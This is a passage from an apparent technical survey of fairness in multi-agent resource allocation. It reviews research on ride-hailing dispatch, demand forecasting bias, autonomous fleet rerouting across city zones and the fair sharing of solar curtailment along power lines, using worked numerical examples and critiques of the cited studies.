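| Option for the car | Gap from average | Score with β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 5, no penalties |
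|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rider (rate 0.9) | −0.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Second rider (rate 0.4) | +0.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Stay free | none | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without the fairness term, the car goes to the first rider. It goes to the second rider once β exceeds 0.4. An operator can change β at any time because the values 3.0, 2.8 and 3.5 do not change with it.

The last column shows a variant that helps pairs with below-average service but doesn't penalize the others. The difference matters when another car, with the same learned values, can reach only the first rider. At β = 5, the basic version gives that ride a score of 3.0, less than the 3.5 for staying free, so the solver leaves the car empty. The rates become more equal, but only because a rider from a well-served pair goes without a car. Under the variant, the ride keeps its score of 4.0, so the solver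 assigns the car to it.

This is why the variant lost fewer rides in the experiments. Kumar and colleagues found that it offered a better trade-off between fairness and total service for both riders and drivers. At the extreme, the basic version reached more equal outcomes but lost more rides, since perfect equality may be possible only by holding back the best-served groups.

#### A guarantee for the worst-served group

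Kumar and colleagues also prove a theorem about the pair with the lowest service rate. Suppose that, without the fairness term, the solver leaves one of that pair's requests unserved while a car that could have taken it gets a request from another pair or none at all. Then some β above zero gives the pair a higher service rate after the assignment than it would have had without the term. The proof assumes that each car accepts at most one new request at a time. With a large enough β, the gap outweighs everything else in the score, so the solver gives the worst-served pair's riders priority for any car that can reach them.

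The condition requires a free car within reach. In the Manhattan test described below, a rider could wait no more than five minutes for pickup, so if no free car is that close, no value of β helps. The guarantee also covers a single assignment rather than a whole day. Sending a car to one pair's rider changes where cars are a few minutes later, and another pair may then be the worst served.

#### The Manhattan test

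The main experiment simulated 24 hours of taxi demand in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles. It combined the rider term with a similar term for drivers, which has its own weight, δ, and favors drivers with below-average income. Kumar and colleagues compared 175 settings against NeurADP, which maximizes the number of requests served. They used five measures: the overall service rate, the Gini coefficient and minimum of riders' service rates, and the Gini coefficient and minimum of drivers' incomes.

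Fifteen of the 175 settings beat NeurADP on all five measures, and in a separate tally, 41 beat it on four. In all fifteen, both β and δ were 2 or less. Fairness could plausibly improve without hurting performance because NeurADP's learned values are only estimates. When two options have nearly equal scores, choosing the fairer one may lose little, and it may sometimes be the better choice.

Luck could partly explain the 15 winning settings out of 175, particularly if an operator chooses one after seeing the results. All 15 had small weights, which makes pure luck less likely, but a company would still want to test its chosen setting on other days.

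Simple Incentives also compared well with FairNN, Kumar and colleagues' name for the approach of Raman and colleagues. FairNN was better than the basic version of Simple Incentives when both served only about 65 percent of requests, but the variant without penalties matched FairNN's fairness while serving many more riders. The rider term also worked with three other dispatchers, including one in which cars choose for themselves, although the comparison allowed the service rate to fall by up to 5 percent.

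*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) reports simulations of 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan from 8 am to noon. At high fairness weights, the variant without penalties distributed trips among drivers less evenly than dispatch with no fairness term. The paper's new method uses the learned long-term value of each action to estimate how much that action would improve a chosen fairness measure, and needs no extra training. Its results for drivers stayed stable at high weights. For riders, it beat the basic version of Simple Incentives, but with the no-penalty rule added, it only matched the older variant.

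Both methods rely on values that a dispatcher learned for efficiency alone, so neither learns which actions lead to fairer service later. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) instead trains one estimator for total benefit and another for fairness, and combines their estimates when it makes a decision. Like FairNN, it accounts for how each decision affects fairness later, and operators can still change the fairness weight after training.

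### A fair wait that depends on drivers' preferences

A rider who gets a car may still wait much longer than someone across town. Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, designed a dispatcher that learns to reduce both the length and the unevenness of waits, while limiting how often it sends drivers to places they avoid. Its reward for serving rider $i$ is

$$r_i = -(1-\alpha)\,w_i \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k - w^{*}\right)^2$$

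where $w_i$ is the rider's wait, $K$ is the number of riders in the same zone and hour, and $w^{*}$ is a benchmark for how long a wait there should be. The first part rewards short waits. The second penalizes waits that differ from the benchmark in either direction, and α sets the balance.

The system treats drivers' preferences as a constraint. It uses each driver's past trips to identify preferred zones, which are those the driver often visits. It counts zones near these as acceptable and all others as unwanted. Sending a driver to an unwanted destination incurs a cost that grows with the destination's distance from the nearest preferred zone. The dispatcher maximizes its total expected reward, $J_r$, while keeping the total expected cost, $J_c$, below a limit $\xi$.

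Training handles the limit through a Lagrange multiplier, written here as $\mu$, which acts as a price on the cost:

$$L = J_r - \mu\,(J_c - \xi)$$

Training alternates between improving the dispatcher at the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight. The weight rises when the constraint is violated, which discourages unwanted trips, and falls towards zero when there is slack, so the dispatcher can focus on reducing waits. The right weight doesn't have to be guessed in advance, as it would with a fixed penalty in the reward.

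In Shenzhen, a simple dispatcher that minimized waits one minute at a time sent drivers to unwanted zones on 18.21 percent of orders. Jiang and colleagues set a target of 15 percent, and HCRide reduced the share to about 14.7 percent. The share varied enough between runs that some probably ended slightly above the target, since training does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

The Shenzhen data covered 1.07 million orders and 1,200 vehicles in 2021, and the New York data covered 214,000 orders and 800 vehicles in 2024. Jiang and colleagues also tried two versions of their system that defined fairness differently, one based on equal waits everywhere and the other on max-min fairness. The table gives the percentage reductions compared with the simple dispatcher.

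| Definition of fairness | Average wait, Shenzhen | Unevenness between zones, Shenzhen | Average wait, New York | Unevenness between zones, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRide's benchmark | 5.5 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| Equal waits | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Max-min | 5.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 13.3 |

The average wait hardly depended on the definition, so the fairer versions did not make riders wait longer. The comparison of unevenness is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues say their fairness measures are based on the variance of waiting times. If they calculated that variance around HCRide's own benchmark, a system trained to meet that benchmark would have an advantage over one trained for equal waits.

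#### How the benchmark treats zones that drivers avoid

The benchmark for a fair wait in a zone is proportional to the usual number of passengers there divided by the number of drivers who prefer to work there. Suppose two zones each usually have 60 passengers an hour. Thirty drivers prefer the north zone and ten prefer the south, so there are two passengers per driver in the north and six in the south. If the benchmark is three minutes in the north, it is nine minutes in the south.

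HCRide's reward can then favor slower service in the south. With α at 0.5 and waits in minutes, a nine-minute wait for everyone there scores −4.5, all of it for the length of the wait, because nine minutes is exactly the benchmark. A six-minute wait scores −7.5, made up of −3 for its length and −4.5 for being three minutes below the benchmark. In this example, the longer wait earns the dispatcher a higher reward whenever α is above 0.25.

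Jiang and colleagues argue that waits should be shorter where the supply of drivers exceeds demand. They object to equal waits everywhere because that standard would ignore how supply and demand vary across a city and over the day. The objection has some merit, since guaranteeing a three-minute wait in a thinly served suburb could require cars to stand idle there while riders downtown wait longer, and drivers who dislike the area would bear much of the burden.

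But the definition counts a longer wait as fair whether drivers avoid a zone because it is far from home, because trips there pay badly, or because they are prejudiced against its residents. Drivers' past visits also reflect where earlier dispatch software sent them, so a zone that received few cars can look like one that few drivers prefer. The constraint then further disadvantages trips that end in such a zone, because it penalizes sending most drivers there.

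However, if poor service leads people in the south to stop requesting rides, the number of passengers per driver falls, and so does the fair wait. The remaining riders might then get faster service, but only because others had given up.

The formula also has an adjustable factor for each zone. Setting it to one third in the south would bring the fair wait there back to three minutes. A city could use these factors to correct for avoidance that it considers illegitimate, but it would first have to decide which zones qualify.

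### Uneven forecasts and where cars wait

The designs above determine which car takes a request, but whether any car is close enough depends on where idle cars are waiting. Companies can move idle cars to places where they forecast demand, which is called rebalancing. If the forecast for a neighborhood is too low, fewer cars will be nearby when people there want rides, even if the matching software treats every request alike.

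There is evidence that forecasts err in this way. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, predicted hourly demand in Chicago on a grid of one-kilometer squares. A standard deep-learning model underestimated demand by an average of 35 percent in majority-Black areas and overestimated it by 1 percent elsewhere. The model was far more accurate overall than simple historical averages, but less accurate in majority-Black areas, where its average error was 1.81 trips an hour, compared with 1.55 for the historical averages.

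Part of the explanation is how errors are measured in training. Zheng and colleagues point out that training a model to reduce percentage errors encourages low forecasts where demand is low. Suppose an area is equally likely to have one request or five in the next hour. A forecast of one is either exactly right or 80 percent too low, for an average error of 40 percent. A forecast of three, the true average, is either 200 percent too high or 40 percent too low, for an average error of 120 percent. Training therefore favors the low forecast, which leaves the area short of cars in the busy hours.

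Zheng and colleagues added a penalty for errors that varied with an area's racial makeup, which reduced the gap between Black and other areas from 36 percentage points to 8. The average error across the city barely changed, rising from 6.36 trips to 6.37.

In *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another forecasting model, which shares information between neighboring zones. It overestimated demand in central Chicago and underestimated it in the south. They reduced the disparity without using data on race, by discouraging similar errors in adjacent zones. Across the models they tested, this raised the average error by 7 or 12 percent, depending on the measure.

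#### From fairer forecasts to waiting times

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, simulated how corrected forecasts would affect riders' wait times. They modified the forecasting model that Zhuang and colleagues examined so that it shared information mainly between nearby zones with similar racial and poverty profiles. In training, they also penalized forecasts that were too high and percentage errors that varied widely between zones.

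The forecasts went into an optimization program that moved idle cars every five minutes. It minimized the sum of empty driving, distance to riders and a penalty for unmet demand. Guo and colleagues weighted the last two terms by zone, from 0.9 to 1, with higher weights for outlying zones that tend to be poorer and have more minority residents. A rider in the highest-weighted zone therefore counts only 11 percent more than one in the lowest-weighted zone.

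The test used one day of demand in Manhattan in June 2019, with 2,000 vehicles and 63 zones. The table shows the average wait and the standard deviation of waits across zones, in seconds. The paper presents the corrected forecast as the version that best balances efficiency and fairness.

| Forecast | Average wait, no zone weights | Spread, no zone weights | Average wait, zone weights | Spread, zone weights |
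|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.79 | 22.80 | 89.83 | 22.52 |
| Corrected | 89.21 | 21.84 | 89.39 | 21.06 |

The corrected forecast alone reduced the spread by about a second, or four percent, while the zone weights alone reduced it by less than a third of a second. Together they reduced it by 1.74 seconds, and the average wait also fell slightly. Efficiency and fairness both improved, as Guo and colleagues say, but no rider would notice a change of this size.

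It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from fairer forecasts. In the version shown in the table, the variance of percentage errors across zones was only about 1 percent lower than in the standard model. Another version cut that variance by nearly half but produced a larger spread in waits, at 21.72 seconds with zone weights. The version with the most even forecasts had the smallest spread, 20.62 seconds, but its average wait was slightly longer. Because these differences are small and come from a single day of demand, some of the ranking is probably noise.

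Guo and colleagues credit much of the benefit to lower forecasts. A forecast that is too high sends cars on unnecessary trips, during which they may be out of reach of real riders. Their corrected version underestimated demand slightly on average, yet it gave shorter average waits than a simulation in which the program knew the true demand. This was possible because the program only approximates how cars and riders will later be matched.

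A fleet has a fixed number of cars, so each zone's share depends mainly on its forecast relative to the others. The shares barely change if every forecast is 10 percent too low, but the South Side's share shrinks if only its forecast is too low, which is the concern about Black neighborhoods in Chicago.

Manhattan is also an easy place to provide even service. The average wait in the simulation was a minute and a half, and fewer than 2 percent of riders went unserved. Guo and colleagues motivate their work by citing the risk that poor service and falling demand will reinforce each other in poorer parts of New York, including the Bronx and lower Brooklyn. The simulation covers neither place, and it uses a fixed record of demand, so demand cannot change in response to better or worse service.

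The simulated cars also go wherever the program sends them, whereas most ride-hailing drivers decide where to wait. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest paying drivers to serve neglected areas, and cite Lyft, which pays drivers a bonus for accepting rides that start in its "Power Zones".

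## Travel delay across city zones in autonomous vehicle fleets

After a matching program assigns a rider a car from a driverless fleet, other software decides how that car crosses the city, and those decisions slow some trips more than others. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues audited this kind of software by simulating fleets on the street networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. Their audit is a useful model for measuring geographic disparity because it separates the effect of a trip's starting point from the effect of its length.

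The fleet coordinators in the audit are routing and planning algorithms rather than trained policies. Researchers also use reinforcement learning to route cars. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with 40 percent of vehicles learning their own routes. When the reward counted only a car's own travel time, other vehicles' trips became 1.7 percent longer. A penalty for delaying others reduced this to 1.1 percent and also shortened the driverless cars' trips. Their study compares kinds of vehicle, not parts of a city as Hu and colleagues do.

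The audit models each city as a network of junctions and road segments, each with room for a limited number of cars. At every time step, a car either moves along one segment or waits. Trips are sampled from real taxi records, so busy pickup areas stay busy. The main comparison has one car per junction (4,594 in Manhattan, 10,147 in San Francisco and 18,702 in Chicago), and all the cars set off at the same time.

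### Comparing trips of similar length

The audit measures each trip's slowdown, which is its actual travel time divided by its free-flow time. Free-flow time is how long the shortest route would take on empty streets. A trip that takes 16 minutes and has a free-flow time of 5 minutes has a slowdown of 3.2.

Slowdown depends on trip length even if no part of the city is at a disadvantage. A five-minute wait doubles the duration of a five-minute trip but adds only a quarter to a twenty-minute one. But longer routes pass more places where traffic can jam. When cars in San Francisco simply took the shortest path, slowdown was higher for longer trips, but under two of the more advanced coordinators it was higher for shorter trips.

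No fixed correction would work for every case, so Hu and colleagues calculate one for each experiment. They sort trips into ten equal groups by free-flow time and subtract the group's average slowdown from each trip's slowdown. The remainder, or residual, shows whether a trip was slow compared with others of similar length. Spatial inequity (SI) is the standard deviation of the zones' average residuals:

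$$r_i = \sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}_{b(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \operatorname{std}_{g}\left(\bar{r}_g\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the slowdown of trip $i$, $\bar{\sigma}_{b(i)}$ is the average for its length group, and $\bar{r}_g$ is the average residual in zone $g$. Every zone counts equally, regardless of how many trips it has.

Suppose a city has two zones, east and west, and two groups of trips, short and long. Three short trips and one long trip start in the east, and one short trip and three long trips start in the west.

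| Length group | Slowdown, east | Slowdown, west | Group average | Residual, east | Residual, west |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.2 (three trips) | 2.4 (one trip) | 3.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Long | 1.8 (one trip) | 1.4 (three trips) | 1.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The average slowdown is 2.85 in the east and 1.65 in the west, so the standard deviation is 0.60. Much of that gap exists because the east has more short trips. The average residuals are +0.225 in the east and −0.225 in the west, so SI is 0.225.

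This correction for trip length can remove real differences between zones. If every short trip started in the east, the method would attribute all of their extra delay to length, even if jammed streets in the east were the real cause. Riders from the east still have an average slowdown of 2.85, whatever the reason, so a city would also want the uncorrected figures. Free-flow time is calculated on the existing street network, so a zone whose residents must take a long detour to reach a bridge shows no disadvantage as long as the route is clear.

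### How congestion creates disparity

On empty streets, every trip has a slowdown of 1 and SI is zero, so any disparity in this measure comes from waiting in traffic. Hu and colleagues found that SI rose with the number of cars in all three cities, under each of the three coordinators they tested across a range of demand. Zones with unusually slow trips tended to be next to each other, so the differences were probably not just noise from zones with few trips.

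Part of the increase in SI may come from longer delays across all trips, because doubling the extra delay on every trip would also double SI. The gap in minutes between riders in the slowest zones and other riders would still widen.

The disparity was also larger when the researchers grouped trips by origin rather than destination. GLC is a recent coordinator that combines citywide shortest paths with local rules for resolving conflicts between cars. Under GLC, SI was 1.01 by origin and 0.49 by destination in Manhattan, 4.54 and 2.42 in Chicago, and 1.23 and 0.84 in San Francisco. Taxi zones differ between cities, so the figures are comparable only within a city. The gap between the two groupings was small in light traffic and widened as traffic grew heavier.

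Starting all the trips at once probably contributes to this result. All the cars are at their origins when the streets are fullest, so an area with many pickups jams immediately. Arrivals are more spread out in time because trips differ in length. The difference between origins and destinations might be smaller in a simulation with departures spread over a day.

### How SPARE reroutes cars

Hu and colleagues propose SPARE ("spatially aware rerouting"), which reroutes a limited number of cars while they are on the road. Each car starts on the route that would be shortest if the streets were empty. For each time step a car has to wait, the software adds one to that car's delay count and one to a waiting count for the junction where it is stuck.

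At regular intervals, the software reviews the fleet. It first halves all the junction counts so that old jams matter less than new ones. It then selects the cars with the highest delay counts, up to a fixed limit, and finds each one the route with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost of a route} = \text{number of segments} + \text{sum of waiting counts at the junctions ahead}$$

Suppose a car's direct route has 8 segments and its junctions have waiting counts that total 10, for a score of 18. A detour has 12 segments and a waiting total of 2, for a score of 14, so the car takes the detour. The rest of the fleet keeps its current routes. GLC's local rules still determine which cars can move at each step, so the comparison with GLC isolates the effect of rerouting.

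The new route is never worse than the old one according to the current counts, but it can turn out slower because all the selected cars are routed using the same counts, and many may end up on the same detour. In Manhattan and San Francisco, total delay was lowest at an intermediate interval between reviews, possibly because very frequent reviews reroute cars before a stable pattern of congestion has formed.

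### Results in the three cities

The table shows origin SI and overhead. Overhead is the fleet's extra travel time as a percentage of its total free-flow time. PIBT is an older planning method, and FAIR-RD gives priority to cars running late.

| Coordinator | Manhattan overhead (%) | Manhattan origin SI | Chicago overhead (%) | Chicago origin SI | San Francisco overhead (%) | San Francisco origin SI |
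|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 367.9 | 1.39 | 3,222.5 | 10.32 | 727.2 | 3.09 |
| PIBT | 251.6 | 1.05 | 1,540.8 | 3.83 | 318.6 | 1.25 |
| FAIR-RD | 292.6 | 1.32 | 1,622.2 | 5.05 | 341.2 | 1.28 |
| GLC | 256.5 | 1.01 | 1,463.4 | 4.54 | 310.3 | 1.23 |
| SPARE | 180.7 | 0.56 | 1,436.3 | 4.16 | 303.2 | 1.20 |

In Manhattan, SPARE reduced origin SI by 45 percent compared with GLC. Lower overall congestion explains only part of this drop. The average slowdown fell from 3.45 to 2.84, so the average delay beyond free-flow time fell by 25 percent. If the delay on every trip had fallen by 25 percent, SI would have fallen by the same percentage. The larger drop in SI means that the remaining delay was spread more evenly. The ratio of the average slowdown in the worst origin zone to that in the best fell from 2.44 to 1.99.

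The improvements were much smaller in Chicago (8 percent) and San Francisco (3 percent). Hu and colleagues attribute this to the street networks, since Manhattan's delay was concentrated at bottlenecks that cars could avoid. They chose SPARE's settings for each city from tests at the same level of demand, while the other methods used settings from their original papers. This gives SPARE an advantage, which matters more for a difference of 3 percent than for one of 45 percent.

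SPARE led on origin SI except in Chicago, where PIBT had a lower SI but a higher overhead. Under PIBT, cars choose their next positions in order of priority. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) explains that a car whose chosen position is occupied temporarily passes its priority to the car in the way, which must then move. If a third car blocks the second, the process repeats. The audit doesn't establish why this led to more even delays across Chicago's origin zones. PIBT's advantage didn't hold when trips were grouped by destination instead of origin, with an SI of 2.93 compared with 2.35 for SPARE.

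The Chicago figures also describe extreme gridlock. With an overhead of 1,436 percent, a ten-minute trip takes more than two and a half hours. The simulation is a stress test, and its figures are not forecasts of delays in a working service.

### Fairness between vehicles and fairness between zones

Travel delay was less equal across Manhattan's origin zones under FAIR-RD than under GLC, even though FAIR-RD is the method in the table designed for fairness. FAIR-RD draws on *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026), which applies max-min fairness to individual vehicles. When cars compete for space, FAIR-RD lets the one with more accumulated delay go first, but it does not change anyone's route, so it changes which cars wait in a jam without clearing the jam.

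FAIR-RD had the highest average slowdown of any method in Manhattan, 4.56, although its total overhead was lower than that of shortest-path routing. This is probably because long trips accumulate more minutes of delay and so get priority. A car 12 minutes late on a 30-minute trip would go ahead of one 6 minutes late on a 5-minute trip, even though the second car's slowdown is higher (2.2 versus 1.4).

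Other routing research defines fairness between drivers making the same trip. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, illustrate the problem with two roads between the same two points. One road might always take 60 minutes, while the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If all drivers choose the second road, everyone takes 60 minutes. Splitting them evenly reduces the average to 45 minutes, but half the drivers take 60 minutes and half take 30.

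Their method balances equal travel times against the lowest total time. On the road networks they tested, it could halve the ratio between the slowest and fastest drivers' travel times on the same trip while adding at most 2 percent to total travel time. However, the ratio doesn't compare drivers who start in different places, so the routing would count as perfectly fair even if everyone leaving one neighborhood were stuck in the same jam. When Hu and colleagues tried five settings of this method in Manhattan, origin SI stayed between 0.94 and 1.00, close to GLC's 1.01.

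In *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) score each trip on time, cost and convenience, and choose routes that make the scores more equal across travelers. In a simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Boston, equity, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient, rose to 0.818 from 0.734 under fixed routes that ignore traffic. Average trip times also fell by 30 to 42 percent, depending on the type of vehicle, so some of the gain in equity probably came from avoiding congestion. The measure covers individual travelers, so it would not show whether the badly served ones came from the same part of the city.

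#### What happens without priority for late cars

SPARE also favors late cars when it decides which ones to reroute. Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out how much this preference matters.

| Version | Manhattan overhead (%) | Manhattan origin SI | Chicago overhead (%) | Chicago origin SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPARE | 180.7 | 0.56 | 1,436.3 | 4.16 |
| Random choice among delayed cars | 182.3 | 0.55 | 1,581.6 | 4.22 |
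| Rerouting that ignores congestion | 254.6 | 0.98 | 1,460.8 | 4.52 |
| No rerouting | 256.5 | 1.01 | 1,462.6 | 4.52 |

Manhattan's improvement in origin SI came from sending cars around traffic jams. Ignoring congestion eliminated nearly all of the improvement, while choosing at random which delayed cars to reroute made almost no difference.

In Chicago, the choice of which cars to reroute affected total delay. Rerouting randomly selected cars produced higher overhead than rerouting none, but it still achieved most of the reduction in origin SI. Prioritizing the most delayed cars therefore helped mainly with efficiency.

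### Where the diverted traffic goes

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google tested similar rerouting on real streets in ten American cities. On alternating days, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city when another route took a similar time. This changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of trips. Typical speeds rose by about 2 percent on the targeted segments and by 0.35 percent across all affected segments, including those that received extra traffic.

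In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many smaller flows, mainly around the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outlying roads absorbed the extra cars and the overall benefit remained. But people who live beside those roads get more traffic even when they are not traveling. By contrast, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found that, in simulations of three cities, widespread use of ordinary navigation put more vehicles on fewer roads, concentrating congestion and emissions in particular areas.

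SI counts only delays to passengers, so it captures neither effect. A coordinator could make trips from every zone equally fast by sending most of the traffic through one neighborhood. To detect this, an audit would need to measure traffic or pollution where cars pass, as well as delay by origin and destination.

The demand data comes only from past taxi trips, so it underrepresents areas that taxis served poorly. The audit also starts after a car has been assigned, which leaves out the wait for pickup. It includes no demographic data, so it supports claims about places but not about poor or minority residents.

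## Solar curtailment along a power line

Power lines can become congested too. On a sunny day, homes with solar panels send surplus power back along the street, which raises the voltage on the line. Appliances work properly only within a limited voltage range, so if the voltage gets too high, the inverter, which converts the panels' output into household current, cuts production. Engineers call this curtailment. The home still has electricity, unlike in a planned outage, but the household loses the value of the energy its panels could have produced.

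How much solar output a household loses to curtailment depends partly on its position on the line. Power normally flows from a transformer to the homes, and the voltage falls along the way. Ehara (2009) explains in *Overcoming PV Grid Issues in Urban Areas*, a report for the International Energy Agency, that solar exports can reverse this flow, and the voltage then rises towards the end of the line. Inverters there tend to cut their output first, which Ehara describes as a possible source of unfairness among users.

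### The last home on the line

Suppose three homes each export 5 kW over a line with equal segments, and each kilowatt flowing through a segment raises the voltage by a small amount $r$. Power from the first home crosses one segment on its way to the transformer, power from the second crosses two, and power from the third crosses three. The total rise at the end of the line is

$$r(1 \times 5 + 2 \times 5 + 3 \times 5) = 30r$$

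If the limit is $27r$, only the last home exceeds it, although its neighbors' exports cause half the rise there. The table shows two ways to lower the voltage by the necessary $3r$.

| Home | Voltage rise before any cut | Cut if only the last home acts | Cut with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15r | 0 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Second | 25r | 0 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Third | 30r | 1 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Total | | 1 kW | 1.5 kW |

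Equal treatment reduces total exports from 14 kW to 13.5 kW because cutting a kilowatt at the first home lowers the voltage at the end of the line only a third as much as cutting a kilowatt at the last home. The price of fairness, which is the share of the total benefit given up for a more even outcome, is therefore 3.6 percent.

An optimizer that maximized total exports would also cut only the last home's exports. Chen and colleagues note that economically efficient control tends to curtail panels near the end of a line more often. More efficient software therefore won't solve the problem unless someone designs it to share the cuts among homes.

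The extra curtailment caused by sharing cuts among homes depends on the line. With equal segments and equal exports, sharing never requires more than twice the smallest possible total cut, however many homes there are. It can require much more if one home sits at the end of a long rural branch, because cuts elsewhere do little to lower the voltage there.

### Losses measured in Japan and Australia

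Field data show that a few homes bear much of the loss, but there is less evidence about how much of this is due to their position on the line. Ueda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis Results of Output Power Loss Due to the Grid Voltage Rise*, studied 553 homes with solar panels in Ota, Japan. On a given day, only a few lost a significant amount of energy, although the others also raised the voltage. Losses were uneven because of differences in line impedance (a line's opposition to current, which increases with its length), differences in the voltage at which inverters began to cut output, and uneven loads on the wires.

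Australia's records are useful because more than three million homes there have solar. *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study (CANVAS)* (Yildiz, Adams et al., 2021) examined 2020 data from 500 solar systems in Adelaide. The average system lost about 13 kWh a year to curtailment, less than 1 percent of its output, but some users lost up to 20 percent. The study probably underestimates the losses because it left out one of the three ways inverters respond to high voltage, the one the researchers expected to cause the most curtailment.

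*Real-world data analysis of distributed PV and battery energy storage system curtailment* (Yildiz, Stringer and colleagues, 2023) later covered all three responses in a sample of 1,300 South Australian households. According to pv magazine's *Distributed PV, battery storage curtailment in low-voltage networks* (2023), the average loss was 1.5 percent for homes with panels alone and 0.2 percent for those that also had a battery, but some sites lost up to 25 percent. The researchers attributed the larger losses to faulty wiring or connections and to high voltage settings at local substations. They suspected that being near the end of the line also contributed, but had no location data to test this.

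In the 2021 study, some of the worst-affected inverters also appeared to shut off at a lower voltage than the Australian standard specified. A household with a faulty connection or a wrong setting needs a repair. Sharing the cuts more evenly would leave the fault in place and reduce the neighbors' solar output.

The 2021 study included interviews and focus groups with 20 South Australian residents, most of whom owned solar panels. Most participants had never heard of curtailment. Once they understood it, many questioned whether panel owners should bear any losses, and some raised possible differences between city and country households. They also wanted installers and power companies to tell them about curtailment openly.

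### Training a controller to share the cuts

An optimizer needs accurate data about the line to share cuts fairly, but network companies often lack it. *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, de Nijs and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a learned controller can share cuts fairly without that data. It simulates ten homes on a single line, using a year of half-hourly household data from Australia.

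A central controller observes each home's consumption, solar output and previous voltage, then decides what share of each home's output to cut. The training method, Soft Actor-Critic, uses one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate how much reward will follow. It also rewards some randomness so that the controller keeps trying alternatives. The reward in each half hour is

$$r_t = \sum_{h}\left[(1-\alpha_{h,t}) - w_1\,g(v_{h,t})\right] - w_2\,f(\alpha_t)$$

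where $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the share of home $h$'s output that the controller cuts and $g(v_{h,t})$ is how far the home's voltage $v_{h,t}$ strays outside the permitted range of 5 percent above or below normal. The fairness penalty is $f(\alpha_t)$, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the importance of voltage and fairness. With no cuts and no penalties, the ten homes earn the maximum reward of 10.

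The first part of the reward depends on the percentage of each home's output that is curtailed, not on the amount of energy or money lost. Halving the output of a home that produces 1 kW therefore lowers the reward as much as halving the output of one that produces 5 kW. The reward also does not include the time-of-day electricity prices that the researchers used to calculate households' costs, even though reducing those costs is a stated aim.

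#### Three definitions of a fair cut

Wei and colleagues used three definitions of fairness from earlier research. Suppose one home has a surplus of 6 kW, its neighbor has a surplus of 2 kW, and the line requires a total cut of 2 kW from either or both.

| Definition | What the penalty discourages | Cut at the home with 6 kW | Cut at the home with 2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | A large cut at any home, in kW | 1 kW | 1 kW |
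| Proportional cuts | A home losing a large share of its surplus | 1.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Equal exports | A curtailed home being left with little to export | 2 kW | 0 kW |

Equal cuts take half of the smaller home's surplus but only a sixth of the larger home's. Aiming for equal exports spares the smaller home any cut, but a household that paid for more panels might object to bearing the whole loss.

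Wei and colleagues applied each definition either to each half hour separately or to the day's total. In the daily version, the controller also receives data on how much each home has already lost. The table shows the mean total curtailment per home in kilowatts, the unit used in the paper. Daily totals are normally measured in kilowatt-hours, so the figures are more useful for comparing the six versions than as absolute amounts.

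| Definition | Fairness in each half hour | Fairness over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 3.25 | 3.02 |
| Proportional cuts | 3.64 | 4.11 |
| Equal exports | 3.75 | 7.09 |

Judging fairness over the day gives the controller more freedom, so it should achieve the same degree of fairness with no more curtailment. Curtailment did not rise for equal cuts, but it rose by 13 percent for proportional cuts and by 89 percent for equal exports. This is probably because the daily versions are harder to learn. The controller receives their fairness penalty only at the end of each day, so it has to learn which of the 48 earlier decisions caused it. Training lasted 30,000 half hours, or only about 625 simulated days.

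#### Comparison with an optimizer that knows the line

The researchers compared the controller with an optimizer that had complete data about the line. They varied the importance of fairness and plotted households' total electricity cost against the Gini coefficient of curtailment. For both methods, a lower Gini coefficient meant a higher cost.

With equal cuts, the learned controller was slightly worse than the optimizer on both cost and fairness, which is a good result for a controller without the line's data. With the other two definitions, it achieved a lower Gini coefficient than the optimizer, but that doesn't mean it was fairer by those definitions, because the Gini coefficient measures differences in the amount of energy cut, while the optimizer's objective was to equalize shares of surplus or exports. In the two-home example, proportional cuts of 1.5 and 0.5 kW have a Gini coefficient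 of 0.25.

The study models one line with ten homes using simplified equations, and does not test a real network. The equations leave out branches, uneven loads between wires and voltage changes from the wider grid. The paper also gives no average curtailment for a controller trained without the fairness penalty, so the six figures cannot show how much the penalty added to curtailment. Because they are averages, they also do not show whether the last home was better off.

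### When fairness raised total curtailment

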